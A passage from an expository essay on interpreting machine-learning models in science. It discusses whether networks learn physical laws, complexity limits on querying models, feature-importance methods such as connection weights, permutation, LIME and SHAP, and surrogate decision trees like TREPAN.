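where m1 and m2 are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network had learned anything like this. They fine-tuned it, which means that they continued its training on a small set of new examples, this time with forces as the outcome. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the others poorly.

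They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used PySR, the evolutionary search program, to find a formula that matched its predictions. PySR found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m1)), and three of the five did not contain the distance. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with a simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and the procedure gave Newton's law every time.

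The odd formulas show that the network's force predictions were far from Newton's law and went wrong in different ways on different samples. They do not mean that the network contained five laws of gravity, because PySR returns a formula for any numbers it receives. A physicist who had looked only at the predicted orbits would have had no reason to suspect these errors.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello. The networks nearly always proposed legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board, their reconstructions often contained errors but frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the true board. The networks had apparently kept enough information about the board to predict legal moves, which was all their training required.

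### Did the test damage the network?

Two replies in 2026 dispute what the orbit experiment shows. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning erased information the network had learned. They repeated the experiment but left the trained network unchanged, and fitted one linear equation to predict the force from the activity of a single layer. On 50 sets of orbits outside the training range, the predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning.

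Internò and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning examples that were too uniform. The original training data contained stars of many masses, but the fine-tuning data contained stars of only one mass. During fine-tuning, the network's representation of speed and distance deteriorated, while its representation of mass survived. When they applied symbolic regression to the unchanged network's predictions, the formula contained the correct 1/r² term and an extra term that is not in Newton's law.

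Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulated supernova, the networks had not learned to predict the explosion well, and the linear equation recovered almost no information about the explosion's energy. But full fine-tuning reached a correlation of 0.71, because the network learned the answer from the new examples. A scientist who relied on fine-tuning would have been wrong about both the planets and the supernova.

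The reply is only a partial defence of the orbit network. A correlation of 0.91 accounts for about 83% of the variation in a quantity that Newton's law gives exactly. Even if researchers can recover a quantity from the network's activity, the network may not use it, as with the features in protein models. Vafa and colleagues had pointed out this limit.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the network failed to learn Newton's law and attribute the failure to its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of initially random numbers, so the network had to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. It only partly succeeded. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover positions from the lists, they got an R² of 0.86, and a network cannot compute distances without accurate positions.

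They gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, which kept small errors from building up. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they received. With 100 positions, a network represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it represented the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough for Newton's law because together they give the planet's location and velocity.

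The networks that received more positions fitted ellipses and made better long-range predictions, so a scientist who chose by prediction error would have picked one of them. Fitting an ellipse is sound physics for one planet and its sun, but a scientist would need to know the force to calculate what would happen if another star passed by. The predicted orbits did not show whether a network used an ellipse or a force, which is the difference a physicist would care about.

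Stronger evidence comes from changing a network's internal activity and observing the effect. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes a study of transformers trained on oscillators that required this kind of causal evidence as well as correlations. The study found that the transformers compute the matrix exponential, a standard method in physics. This is encouraging for simple systems, but the researchers were again looking for something they already knew. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own tests.

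### How hard are the questions in principle?

Even after someone has thought of the right question, answering it may take far longer for a network than for a tree. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proved this for models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no prediction. They studied how the time needed to answer a question grows with the size of the model. For a model that labels pneumonia patients as high or low risk, their three main questions would be:

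- What is the smallest number of facts about this patient that would have to change to alter the prediction?
- What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the prediction, whatever the other facts are? This is called the smallest sufficient reason.
- Given certain facts, such as asthma, how many of the possible patients would the model label low risk?

A decision tree makes it easy to find the smallest change to a patient's facts that would reverse the prediction. For each leaf with the opposite prediction, one counts the answers on its path that differ from the patient's, and the lowest count is the number of facts that must change. One can also count the possible patients who would receive a given prediction by adding up those covered by each leaf that makes it. With 50 yes-or-no inputs, a leaf six questions down covers 2⁴⁴ possible patients. A neural network has no such shortcut,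 and checking every change of up to five of the 50 inputs means running it about 2.4 million times.

The table includes the perceptron, a network without hidden units, which compares one weighted sum with a threshold.

| Question | Decision tree | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
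| Number of agreeing cases | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Fast" means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. One can check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds a solution quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem would probably remain hard even for someone who could solve NP-complete problems instantly. #P-complete problems involve counting all the solutions instead of finding one, and computer scientists generally believe they are harder still.

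Trees are not always the easiest models to analyse. Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a prediction is NP-complete for a tree but easy for a perceptron, where one adds the facts that contribute most to the prediction until they guarantee it. The program described earlier that strips unnecessary tests from a tree's paths avoids this difficulty because it stops when no more tests can be removed, so the reason it finds may not be the shortest. Counting is easier for a tree, although a good estimate is also quick to compute for a perceptron. For multilayer networks, even the estimate is hard to compute under standard assumptions.

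Barceló and colleagues also found that, under a further assumption about complexity and with limits on the precision of the weights, finding the smallest change that alters a prediction is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) covers the opposite problem of finding how many facts could change without altering the prediction. This is again fast for trees and perceptrons but NP-complete for multilayer networks.

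These results support the conventional view that trees are easier to query than networks, but they describe the worst case and measure time relative to the size of the model. If a plant grows wherever at least 11 of 21 conditions hold, a perceptron can express this with 21 equal weights, while a decision tree needs 705,432 leaves. Even a method that is fast relative to the tree's size is little help with a tree that large. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure captures what people mean by interpretability. The measure also assumes that someone has already chosen the question, and a faster algorithm would not have prompted the pneumonia researchers to ask about chest pain.

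### Can outside evidence make up for opacity?

Doctors noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew. An expert may approve a false relation if it runs in the expected direction. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps at the ages of 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump, through changes in activity or health insurance. They suggest that the second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or may be an artefact. They warn readers not to interpret the curves causally, because adding or removing an input can change the curves for the others. A similar model they fitted to hospital readmissions had more than 4,000 terms. Each curve is readable, but there are too many for experts to examine carefully, so a false one could easily escape notice.

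Emily Sullivan argues that understanding is limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about, rather than by opacity. Dermatologists already know that the appearance of a mole is related to skin cancer, so a network that recognises melanoma in photographs has good independent evidence behind it, even if nobody can read the network. A network that guesses people's sexual orientation from their faces has no such evidence behind it, however well it scores. By this standard, a readable decision tree trained on paintings is worse than an opaque network trained on well-chosen climate data, which seems right.

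Eamon Duede argues that scientists can use an opaque model to find an idea and then justify it in some other way. In a well-known example, mathematicians trained a network to predict one property of knots from several others. Its success suggested a connection between these properties, which the mathematicians worked out and proved, so accepting the theorem doesn't require trusting the network.

Particle physicists have reason to accept opaque models because they can simulate collisions from established theory, which gives them as many test cases with known answers as they like. In *Introduction to the VERaiPHY Initiative*, Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues (2026) want to develop common statistical standards for such validation. For example, if a network gives a 68% interval for each measurement, about 68% of those intervals should contain the true value, which physicists can check by counting.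 Grosso and colleagues think understanding is still necessary. They write that a network that reproduces the data perfectly might encode the existence of a dark matter particle, but physics needs results in terms of constituents, symmetries and interactions.

These defences are convincing where scientists can test an idea independently of the model, by a proof, a laboratory experiment or a trusted simulation. In the pneumonia project, that test would have been a clinical trial, and the researchers rejected the network because a trial might have harmed patients. An ecologist who predicts where a species will live in 2080 cannot run an experiment to test the prediction. In such cases, reading the model is one of the few checks available beforehand.

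### Building knowledge into the model

Scientists can avoid some checks by building domain knowledge into the model as a constraint. For example, a hydrologist who is certain that more rain never lowers a river's flow can impose a monotonicity constraint. In a network with one hidden layer, when rain increases by 1, each active hidden unit changes the prediction by its incoming weight for rain times its outgoing weight. If training keeps all of these products at zero or above, more rain can never lower the prediction, and nobody has to inspect the network to confirm it. The earlier plant network would break this rule because its products for rain are 2 and −3. Programs that grow trees can impose the same constraint by rejecting splits that give the wetter side a lower prediction, which would have prevented the fault at 20 mm in the river model.

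Researchers can constrain an evolutionary search through its score. When Internò and colleagues used PySR on simulated fluids, they added a penalty of 10¹² to any formula with inconsistent units. In one simulation, the search returned E ≈ 1.48 · P for energy and pressure, close to the true relation, E = 1.5 · P.

Keivan (2026) lists several other constraints, these ones in the design of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. One uses the triangle inequality, which means that if two parts of a protein are each within 5 ångströms of a third, they cannot be more than 10 ångströms apart. Training also penalises structures in which atoms overlap, and a final step adjusts the predicted structure to lower its energy. Keivan argues that small datasets make such specialised assumptions necessary. Liu and colleagues' limit of two past positions is a much weaker assumption,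 since it includes nothing about gravity, but it was enough to produce a network that represents forces. It also made long-range predictions worse, so a constraint that brings a model closer to the known mechanism can reduce its accuracy.

A constraint, like a test, covers only the problems someone thought of. The pneumonia researchers could have forced their network never to treat asthma as protective, but chest pain would still have lowered the predicted risk. The asthma effect might also have returned through a related input such as wheezing, which the data recorded, if the network had learned that patients who wheeze are safer.

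The constraint may also be wrong. Too much rain kills some plants, and a model that isn't allowed to predict this will fit the wet sites badly or attribute the deaths to something else. Even when a constraint is right, scientists cannot afterwards cite the model as evidence for it. If a hydrologist required that rain never lower the predicted flow, the fitted model would show that pattern however the river behaved.

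## How can one find out which inputs drive a network's predictions?

The researchers on the pneumonia project suspected that their network treated asthma as protective, but they could not check this by reading its weights. Several methods now estimate how much each input contributes to a network's predictions. The oldest methods calculate each input's importance from the weights, and ecologists used them on networks with a few hidden units. Other methods change the inputs and record how the predictions change, so they work on any model.

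### Adding up the weights

In a network with one hidden layer, the effect of input i through hidden unit j depends on the product w_ji·v_j, the incoming weight times the outgoing weight. Garson's algorithm, published in 1991, turns the sizes of these products into shares. In the form that Kingston and colleagues describe, each input gets the score

S_i = Σ_j ( |w_ji v_j| / Σ_k |w_jk v_j| ),

and its relative importance is S_i divided by the total of all the scores. The connection weight method keeps the signs and simply adds the products:

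C_i = Σ_j w_ji v_j.

Take the small plant network from earlier, in which T is temperature and R is rainfall:

abundance = 3 + 2·max(0, T + R − 1) − 3·max(0, R − T).

The products are 2 and 3 for temperature, and 2 and −3 for rain. Within each hidden unit, the two inputs have products of equal size, so Garson's algorithm assigns each input 50% of the importance. The connection weight method sums each input's products, which gives 5 for temperature and −1 for rain.

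Kingston and colleagues object that Garson's algorithm ignores signs. If an input raises the prediction through one unit and lowers it through another, the two effects should partly cancel, but the algorithm counts both in full. The outgoing weight v_j appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula and cancels, so a hidden unit that barely affects the prediction counts as much as one that dominates it.

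*Variable importance using connection weights*, the manual page for the widely available program NeuralNetTools, lists the cancelling of opposite signs as an advantage of the connection weight method. It also notes that the method extends to several hidden layers, whereas Garson designed his for one.

### Which weight method is better?

In *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables*, Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek (2003) compared seven methods on a network that predicted the density of brown trout nests from features of the stream. They preferred a method based on partial derivatives, which measure how fast the prediction changes as each input changes, because it gave the most complete results. A method based on the network's weights ranked the inputs well but was unstable. But nobody knew how much each feature mattered to the trout, so the comparison could not show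 which method was right.

Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, simulated data in which they had set the importance of each input. The connection weight method was the only one that consistently ranked every input correctly, and its rankings had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking. The other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74, and Garson's algorithm, then the most common in ecology, scored lowest.

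The insect network gives a different result. It computes the mismatch between hatching date x1 and leafing date x2 as max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1). Both outgoing weights are 1, so the connection weights are

C_1 = 1 − 1 = 0 and C_2 = −1 + 1 = 0.

By this measure neither date matters, although the prediction depends on nothing else. Garson's algorithm gives each date half, which is correct.

The connection weight method adds up the hidden units' effects as if the units were all active together. In the insect network the two units are never active together, so effects that cancel in the sum never cancel in a prediction. Cancelling can remove noise from the weights if an input pushes the prediction the same way throughout its range, but it can remove the input's real effect if the direction changes.

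The sums also depend on how the network represents the relation. The three-unit network described earlier, 2·max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2) − max(0, x1), makes identical predictions, but its sums are 1 and −1. NeuralNetTools advises against comparing the sums between models, and this difference is a good reason to follow that advice.

The 2004 ranking therefore cannot hold for every kind of relation. Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, reports the opposite result from a simulation in which Garson's algorithm was preferable to the connection weight method in every sample. Fischer blames shortcomings in the design of earlier comparisons. An ecologist with one field dataset who doesn't know the form of the relation can't tell from either study which method to trust.

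### Testing the weights against shuffled outcomes

A network trained on noisy data gives some weight even to irrelevant inputs. In 2002, Olden and Jackson proposed a randomisation test to show how much weight could arise by chance. The researcher trains a network and notes its connection weights, then shuffles the outcomes among the records to remove any real relation between inputs and outcomes, and trains a new network. The researcher repeats the shuffling and retraining many times, and keeps an input only if its original connection weight is larger in magnitude than, say, 95% of those from the shuffled data.

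Kingston and colleagues used a variant of this test on the simulated series described earlier. They removed the inputs and hidden units that failed the test, retrained the network and tested again. After four rounds with one training algorithm and seven with another, they had removed every hidden unit and all inputs except the three correct ones. The connection weights in one of the final networks were 0.31, −0.68 and −0.56, close to the true values of 0.3, −0.6 and −0.5. The misleading 15-input network came from the first round, so the later rounds removed an error that did not show up in the prediction scores.

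That series followed a linear rule, which suits connection weights. On the two-unit insect network, the test would discard both dates, because a connection weight of zero can never stand out from the shuffled ones.

### Plotting the response to one input

Lek's profile method plots a network's predictions as one input moves from its lowest to its highest value and the others stay fixed. It does not use the network's weights. *Visualization and Analysis Tools for Neural Networks* (Beck, 2022) describes a version that takes 100 steps along the input and repeats the plot with the other inputs held at their minimum, their maximum, and four levels in between.

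For the insect, the profiles of hatching date are easy to interpret. As hatching gets later, harm rises steadily if leafing is held at the start of the season and falls steadily if it is held at the end. For leafing dates in between, each curve is a V with its lowest point at the leafing date. Because the low point moves with the leafing date, a reader can work out that harm depends on the mismatch between the two dates.

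A partial dependence plot uses a single curve instead. For each value of x1, the researcher gives that value to every record in the data, leaves the records' other inputs alone, and averages the predictions:

PD(x1) = (1/n) Σ_k f(x1, x2k).

If all leafing dates are equally common, this average is x1² − x1 + 0.5, the same mid-season dip as in an additive model. Someone who saw only this curve would conclude that insects should hatch in mid-season. Plotting the separate curves with the average would show that the best date depends on the food plant.

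### Shuffling an input

To measure permutation importance, a researcher scores the trained network on held-out data, shuffles one input's values across the records, and scores the network again. The rise in error is that input's importance. Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007), in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, introduced a closely related method to ecologists. On simulated data with linear, nonlinear and collinear relations, the method ranked the inputs correctly every time and performed at least as well as the connection weight method.

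If the two dates are independent and spread evenly over the season, shuffling either one raises the insect network's mean squared error from 0 to 0.1. Predicting the average harm for every insect would give an error of only 0.056, so the network with a shuffled date is less accurate than that constant prediction. In the plant network, with temperature and rain also spread evenly, shuffling temperature adds 1.57 to the squared error and shuffling rain adds 0.57. Temperature is nearly three times as important as rain by this measure, whereas Garson's algorithm rated them equal and the connection weights differed by a factor of five.

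A permutation score doesn't show whether an input matters more than chance would allow. Mandel and Barnett (2024) test this in *Permutation-Based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks*. They compute the slope of the prediction with respect to an input at every record, square the slopes and average them. They then shuffle that input, train a new network on the shuffled data, and repeat this many times to see how large the average gets by chance. Squaring keeps positive and negative slopes from cancelling, which is the problem with the connection weights. The insect network's slope for hatching date is 1 for late insects and −1 for early ones, so the slopes may average to zero, but their squares average to 1.

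A second test by Mandel and Barnett checks whether an effect is nonlinear. In simulations with 500 records, it detected an effect shaped like an absolute value 94% of the time and wrongly flagged a linear effect as nonlinear 5% of the time, the intended error rate. It takes a lot of computing time because a test with 500 shuffles requires training 500 extra networks for each input.

### Explaining one prediction with LIME or SHAP

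Permutation importance describes a network's behaviour over a whole dataset, but a doctor may want to know why the network rated one patient as high risk. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains a single prediction with a small linear model that holds only near that case. It creates many slightly altered copies of the patient's data and runs the network on each. It then fits the linear model, a weighted sum of the inputs, to the network's predictions, counting the closest copies most.

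Near an insect that hatches at 0.3 and whose food plant comes into leaf at 0.6, the network's output is x2 − x1, so LIME gives −1 for hatching and 1 for leafing. For an insect with perfect timing, moving either date in either direction does equal harm, so the best straight line is flat and LIME gives zero for both dates. The size of the neighbourhood also matters, because if copies of the first insect cross the diagonal, where the signs reverse, both numbers shrink towards zero.

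SHAP, published by Lundberg and Lee in 2017, divides a prediction among the inputs using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. Some inputs keep their actual values, and the program replaces the rest with values from a reference case or from a sample of the data. If f(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in the set S keep their values, and there are n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

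φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. In words, the program reveals the inputs one by one, notes how far the prediction moves when it reveals input i, and averages this over all possible orders.

Suppose an insect hatches at 0.9 and its food plant comes into leaf at 0.7, so the harm is 0.2. Take as the reference an insect and a plant that both start at 0, with no harm. Revealing the hatching date first raises the prediction by 0.9, and revealing the leafing date then lowers it by 0.7. In the other order, the leafing date raises the prediction by 0.7 and the hatching date lowers it by 0.5. The Shapley values are therefore

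hatching: (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.2
leafing: (−0.7 + 0.7)/2 = 0.

They add up to 0.2, the difference between the prediction and the reference, as Shapley values always do. But they depend heavily on the reference:

| Reference | Hatching date | Leafing date |
|---|---|---|
| Both dates at the start of the season | 0.2 | 0 |
| Both dates at the end of the season | 0 | 0.2 |
| Average over all pairs of dates | −0.007 | −0.127 |

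The last row is negative because this insect suffers less than the average harm of 0.333. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, argues that this dependence on the reference is acceptable because each reference corresponds to a different question. The mistake, it argues, is to leave the reference unstated or to present the result as the only correct one. That seems right, and it implies that a chart of SHAP values is almost meaningless without a stated reference.

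Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. With 20 inputs there are about a million sets to evaluate, and each further input doubles the number. SHAP programs therefore use approximations, whose accuracy depends on the type of model.

### What correlated inputs do to each method

Suppose an ecologist records temperature with two thermometers that always agree, and the correct coefficient for temperature is 0.6. A model can give the thermometers weights of 0.3 and 0.3, or 5 and −4.4, and make the same predictions either way. Methods based on weights would report very different importances for these two models. Real inputs seldom agree exactly, but the more closely they match, the less the data constrain how a network divides the weight between them.

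Shuffling one thermometer's readings understates the importance of temperature. If the model uses both thermometers equally, the prediction moves half as far as it would if both readings changed, so the squared error rises by a quarter as much. If the ecologist instead removed one thermometer and retrained the model, the error would not rise. LIME would split the effect evenly between the thermometers.

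Shuffling can also exaggerate an input's importance when that input is correlated with another. Hatching and leafing both follow the warmth of the spring, so suppose they are never more than a tenth of the season apart in the data. Shuffling the hatching dates puts them a third of the season apart on average. The network never saw such large gaps in training, and the measured importance comes largely from its predictions for these cases. Mandel and Barnett acknowledge that their significance test has this weakness, because it assumes that the shuffled input is uncorrelated with the others.

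Partial dependence plots average over the same impossible cases. Lek's profiles can be worse, because holding every other input at its maximum may describe a site that is both the highest and the warmest in the survey. Franceschini and colleagues (2019) point out that the values used in the profile method, and in methods that perturb inputs or take derivatives, may have no ecological meaning. Beck's program partly addresses this by grouping the records into clusters of similar sites and holding the other inputs at each cluster's average, which is more likely to resemble a real site.

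SHAP comes in two versions that treat correlation differently. The interventional version replaces the hidden inputs without regard to the known ones, so it too creates impossible cases. The conditional version replaces them with values that are plausible given the known inputs. Suppose a model uses only the first thermometer, and its prediction is one unit above average. The interventional version gives the first thermometer 1 and the second 0. In the conditional version, either reading is enough to determine the prediction, so each thermometer gets 0.5, although the model never uses the second. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two versions can differ by an arbitrary factor when inputs are perfectly correlated. The conditional version is also much harder to compute, because it requires an estimate of how all the inputs vary together.

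### Checking explanations against known answers

These methods are slow on large networks, which is one reason researchers developed others specifically for neural networks, according to *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026). Most of these specialized methods use the network's gradient, which lists the slope of the prediction with respect to each input. Training software can calculate all the slopes in a single backward pass.

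Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, tested eight such methods on an artificial climate problem. The inputs were a million simulated maps showing how far sea surface temperature departed from normal at 458 points. The outcome was a sum of 458 separate curves, one for each point, so the researchers knew exactly how much each point contributed. They trained a network with six hidden layers, which explained 99% of the variation in new cases, and compared each method's importance maps with the true contributions.

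The plain gradient had almost no correlation with the true contributions. It measures sensitivity, or how much the outcome would change if a patch of ocean became slightly warmer, which can even have the opposite sign from the patch's contribution. If each degree of warming adds 0.5 to the outcome and the patch is 2 degrees cooler than normal, its gradient is 0.5 but its contribution is −1.

Multiplying each slope by the input's departure from normal raised the average correlation to about 0.8. Three other methods did equally well. One was integrated gradients, which averages the slopes along a straight line from a reference case to the actual one and multiplies the result by the distance. Another set each input to zero in turn and recorded the change in the prediction. The last was a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the prediction back through the layers and divides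 it among the units that contributed. The four methods are mathematically similar, and two are identical for the type of network used, so their results do not count as four independent successes.

A variant of relevance propagation that follows only positive contributions performed worse. In one example it marked the whole Atlantic as raising the prediction, when the Atlantic had lowered it. A scientist with a plausible explanation for a positive effect would have had no reason to doubt the map.

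The benchmark did not include LIME or SHAP, and its outcome was a sum of separate curves, so no input changed the effect of another. The insect example is difficult because its inputs do interact. For the insect that hatched at 0.9, integrated gradients starting from the beginning of the season would give hatching a contribution of 0.9 and leafing a contribution of −0.7. Shapley values with the same reference were 0.2 and 0. Both pairs add up to the harm of 0.2, and no further data about insects could show that either pair is wrong.

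Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, studied the Lorenz-63 system, in which the inputs do interact. The system consists of three equations from a simplified model of convection. Its state circles within one of two lobes and switches between them chaotically. The researchers trained a network to predict the state a short time ahead, with an R² of 0.9999. Because they knew the equations, they could calculate the true slopes and, from those, a physical counterpart for each family of methods.

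The methods fell into three groups, each of which included its own physical counterpart. The first group measured sensitivity. The second multiplied slopes by the inputs or used relevance propagation. The third, integrated gradients and Shapley values, used a reference chosen by the researcher. Across all inputs and outputs, the signed results of the first two groups were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.02. Sensitivity to x and y was highest between the lobes, where a small push determines which way the system goes. The methods that multiply by the input gave x and y little importance there because both values are close to zero.

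Higgs and colleagues conclude that the families address different questions and that no single explanation is the true one. The difference in questions accounts for much of the disagreement between methods, but not all of it. Even within the second group, the results of multiplying slopes by inputs had a correlation of 0.95 with two forms of relevance propagation but only 0.68 with the form that follows positive contributions. Higgs and colleagues also found that the network's explanations could be furthest from the physics where its forecasts were best, so a scientist can't use forecast accuracy to decide which explanations to believe.

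### Can exact Shapley values mislead?

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argue that even exact Shapley values can mislead. Their examples are models with yes-or-no inputs. The two researchers count an input as irrelevant if it belongs to none of the smallest sets of facts that guarantee a prediction. These sets are like the sufficient reasons described earlier for decision trees.

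An invented example shows the conflict. Suppose a plant grows at wet sites that are warm or sunny, and at dry sites that are cool and sunny, and that all eight combinations of conditions are equally common. At a warm, wet, sunny site, the plant is present, and the two smallest sets of facts that guarantee this are "warm and wet" and "wet and sunny". Warmth is therefore relevant, but its Shapley value is zero. If the site is already known only to be wet, learning that it is warm raises the probability of the plant from 0.75 to 1. If the site is known only to be sunny, learning that it is warm lowers the probability from 0.75 to 0.5. When the facts are added in any other order, warmth changes nothing, so the two effects cancel, much as opposing effects do in the connection weight method.

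The opposite error is also possible. If a plant grows wherever it is warm or dry, warmth alone guarantees that it grows at a warm, wet site. Wetness still gets a Shapley value of −0.125, because it would lower the predicted chance of growth if the temperature were unknown.

Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that people who use Shapley values in high-risk decisions will inevitably overlook important inputs and give weight to unimportant ones. Their experiments also suggest little or no correlation between exact Shapley values and the output of the SHAP program, which would be a separate problem with SHAP's approximation. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva disclose that the NeurIPS conference rejected the paper and recommend that readers see the public reviews.

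The word "refutation" is too strong, because Shapley values measure an average effect over many hypothetical sites, and in the example warmth makes no difference on average. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly treats the choice of reference as part of the question. Still, the examples do refute a common way of reading SHAP charts. A botanist might take a value of zero to mean that the model ignores warmth, or that warmth cannot help guarantee that the model predicts the plant, and would be wrong either way.

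### What the network uses and what matters in nature

A method can describe a network correctly even when the network has learned the wrong relations. Mamalakis and colleagues also fitted a linear regression to their ocean data. Multiplying each input by its slope gives a linear model's contributions exactly, so the explanation of the regression contained no error. Yet the explanation's average correlation with the true contributions was only about 0.55, because the regression explained 65% of the variation and had learned the wrong relation at many points.

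Part of the network's shortfall probably has the same cause. Integrated gradients would recover every contribution if applied to the true sum of curves, but on the network the correlation was about 0.8. Neighbouring patches of ocean tend to be warm or cool together, so a network can shift some of the effect from one patch to the next and still predict almost perfectly. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a follow-up on image networks, cautions that explanations will never exactly match the known answer because a network only approximates the function it learned from.

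How a scientist should treat correlated inputs depends on the purpose of the analysis. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) gives the example of genes that are active together. Several may carry the same signal, and an analysis can reasonably give importance to all of them, even though a model would need only one. This helps find a group of genes worth studying, but it doesn't identify the gene that causes the effect, which may not have been measured.

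If a network relied on water clarity to predict the algae in Lake Kasumigaura, any sound method would rate clarity as important, even though clearing the water would not remove the algae. To find out what would remove them, researchers have to change a possible cause, for example by lowering the phosphate in an enclosed part of the lake, and then measure the chlorophyll.

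## Can a network be turned into rules or a formula?

A researcher who knows which inputs matter to a network may still not know what the network does with them. To find out, the researcher can run the network on many cases and fit a decision tree or a formula to its predictions. A readable model that imitates an opaque one in this way is called a surrogate. LIME builds a surrogate that imitates the network only near a single case, but a surrogate can also imitate the whole network.

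### Growing a tree from a network's answers

*Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, a program that grows a decision tree on a network's predictions. An ordinary program such as C4.5 chooses every question using only the recorded cases, which soon run out. With 303 heart patients, each group contains only about 19 patients after four questions. TREPAN can add artificial cases. To choose a question for patients over 60 with high blood pressure, it generates patients who meet both conditions, runs the network on them, and treats the network's predictions as the outcomes. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question.

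TREPAN always splits the leaf where it stands to gain the most agreement with the network. It ranks the leaves by

share of cases that reach the leaf × (1 − fidelity at the leaf).

A leaf that receives 10% of the cases and matches the network on half of them scores 0.05. TREPAN would split it before a leaf that receives 40% and matches on 90%, which scores 0.04. TREPAN does not split a leaf once nearly all its cases have the same label. Craven and Shavlik also limited every tree to 15 questions.

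A question can also combine several conditions, as in "do at least two of these three hold?" An ordinary tree would have to be huge to predict where the plant from earlier grows, which is wherever at least 11 of 21 conditions hold, but a tree that allows such combined questions needs only one.

Craven and Shavlik compared the networks, the trees that C4.5 grew from the recorded outcomes, and the trees that TREPAN grew from the networks. Fidelity is the share of test cases that TREPAN's tree and the network labelled the same way. Promoters are stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins.

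| Data | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions (C4.5 / TREPAN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 |

The networks were the most accurate on all four datasets. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four, significantly so on all but the promoters, so even a researcher who wanted only an accurate tree would have benefited from training a network first. TREPAN's trees were also smaller, although the ten questions in the tree for protein-coding DNA contained 36 conditions in total. Craven and Shavlik measured comprehensibility by tree size and did not test any readers.

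TREPAN shares a weakness with several methods for measuring importance. It draws each value of an artificial patient separately, so it can produce patients who could not exist. It may then add questions to the tree just to match the network's arbitrary predictions for them.

TREPAN needs only a model's predictions, so it works on any opaque model. Later experiments applied it to ensembles of networks and to numerical outcomes. An extracted tree can match the model poorly on new cases, so researchers have since added calibrated estimates of how closely the two agree. They have also found a way to extract a tree when the training records are private, using a second network that takes the first one's weights as input and outputs a tree.

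### What can a surrogate with 90% fidelity hide?

A tree can be nearly as accurate as a network and still be a poor guide to its predictions. On the promoter data, TREPAN's tree was only 3 percentage points less accurate than the network, but the two disagreed on 14.3% of the sequences. Each sequence either is a promoter or isn't, so exactly one model was right whenever they disagreed. The network alone must have been right on 8.65% of all sequences, and the tree alone on 5.65%.

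Rudin's main objection to explaining opaque models starts from such disagreements. She argues that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong about the model in some cases, and one that agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten.

The cases where a surrogate tree disagrees with the network may be the most important. Suppose a network rates 1,000 pneumonia patients and a surrogate tree agrees with it on 900. Of the other 100, 80 are elderly people with asthma. The network rates them as low risk because it has learned the misleading asthma pattern. The tree has no question about asthma and rates them as high risk because of their age. A doctor would find the tree sensible and might therefore approve the network, which would send these patients home. Measuring fidelity separately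 for patients with asthma would expose the problem, but someone would first have to suspect that asthma mattered.

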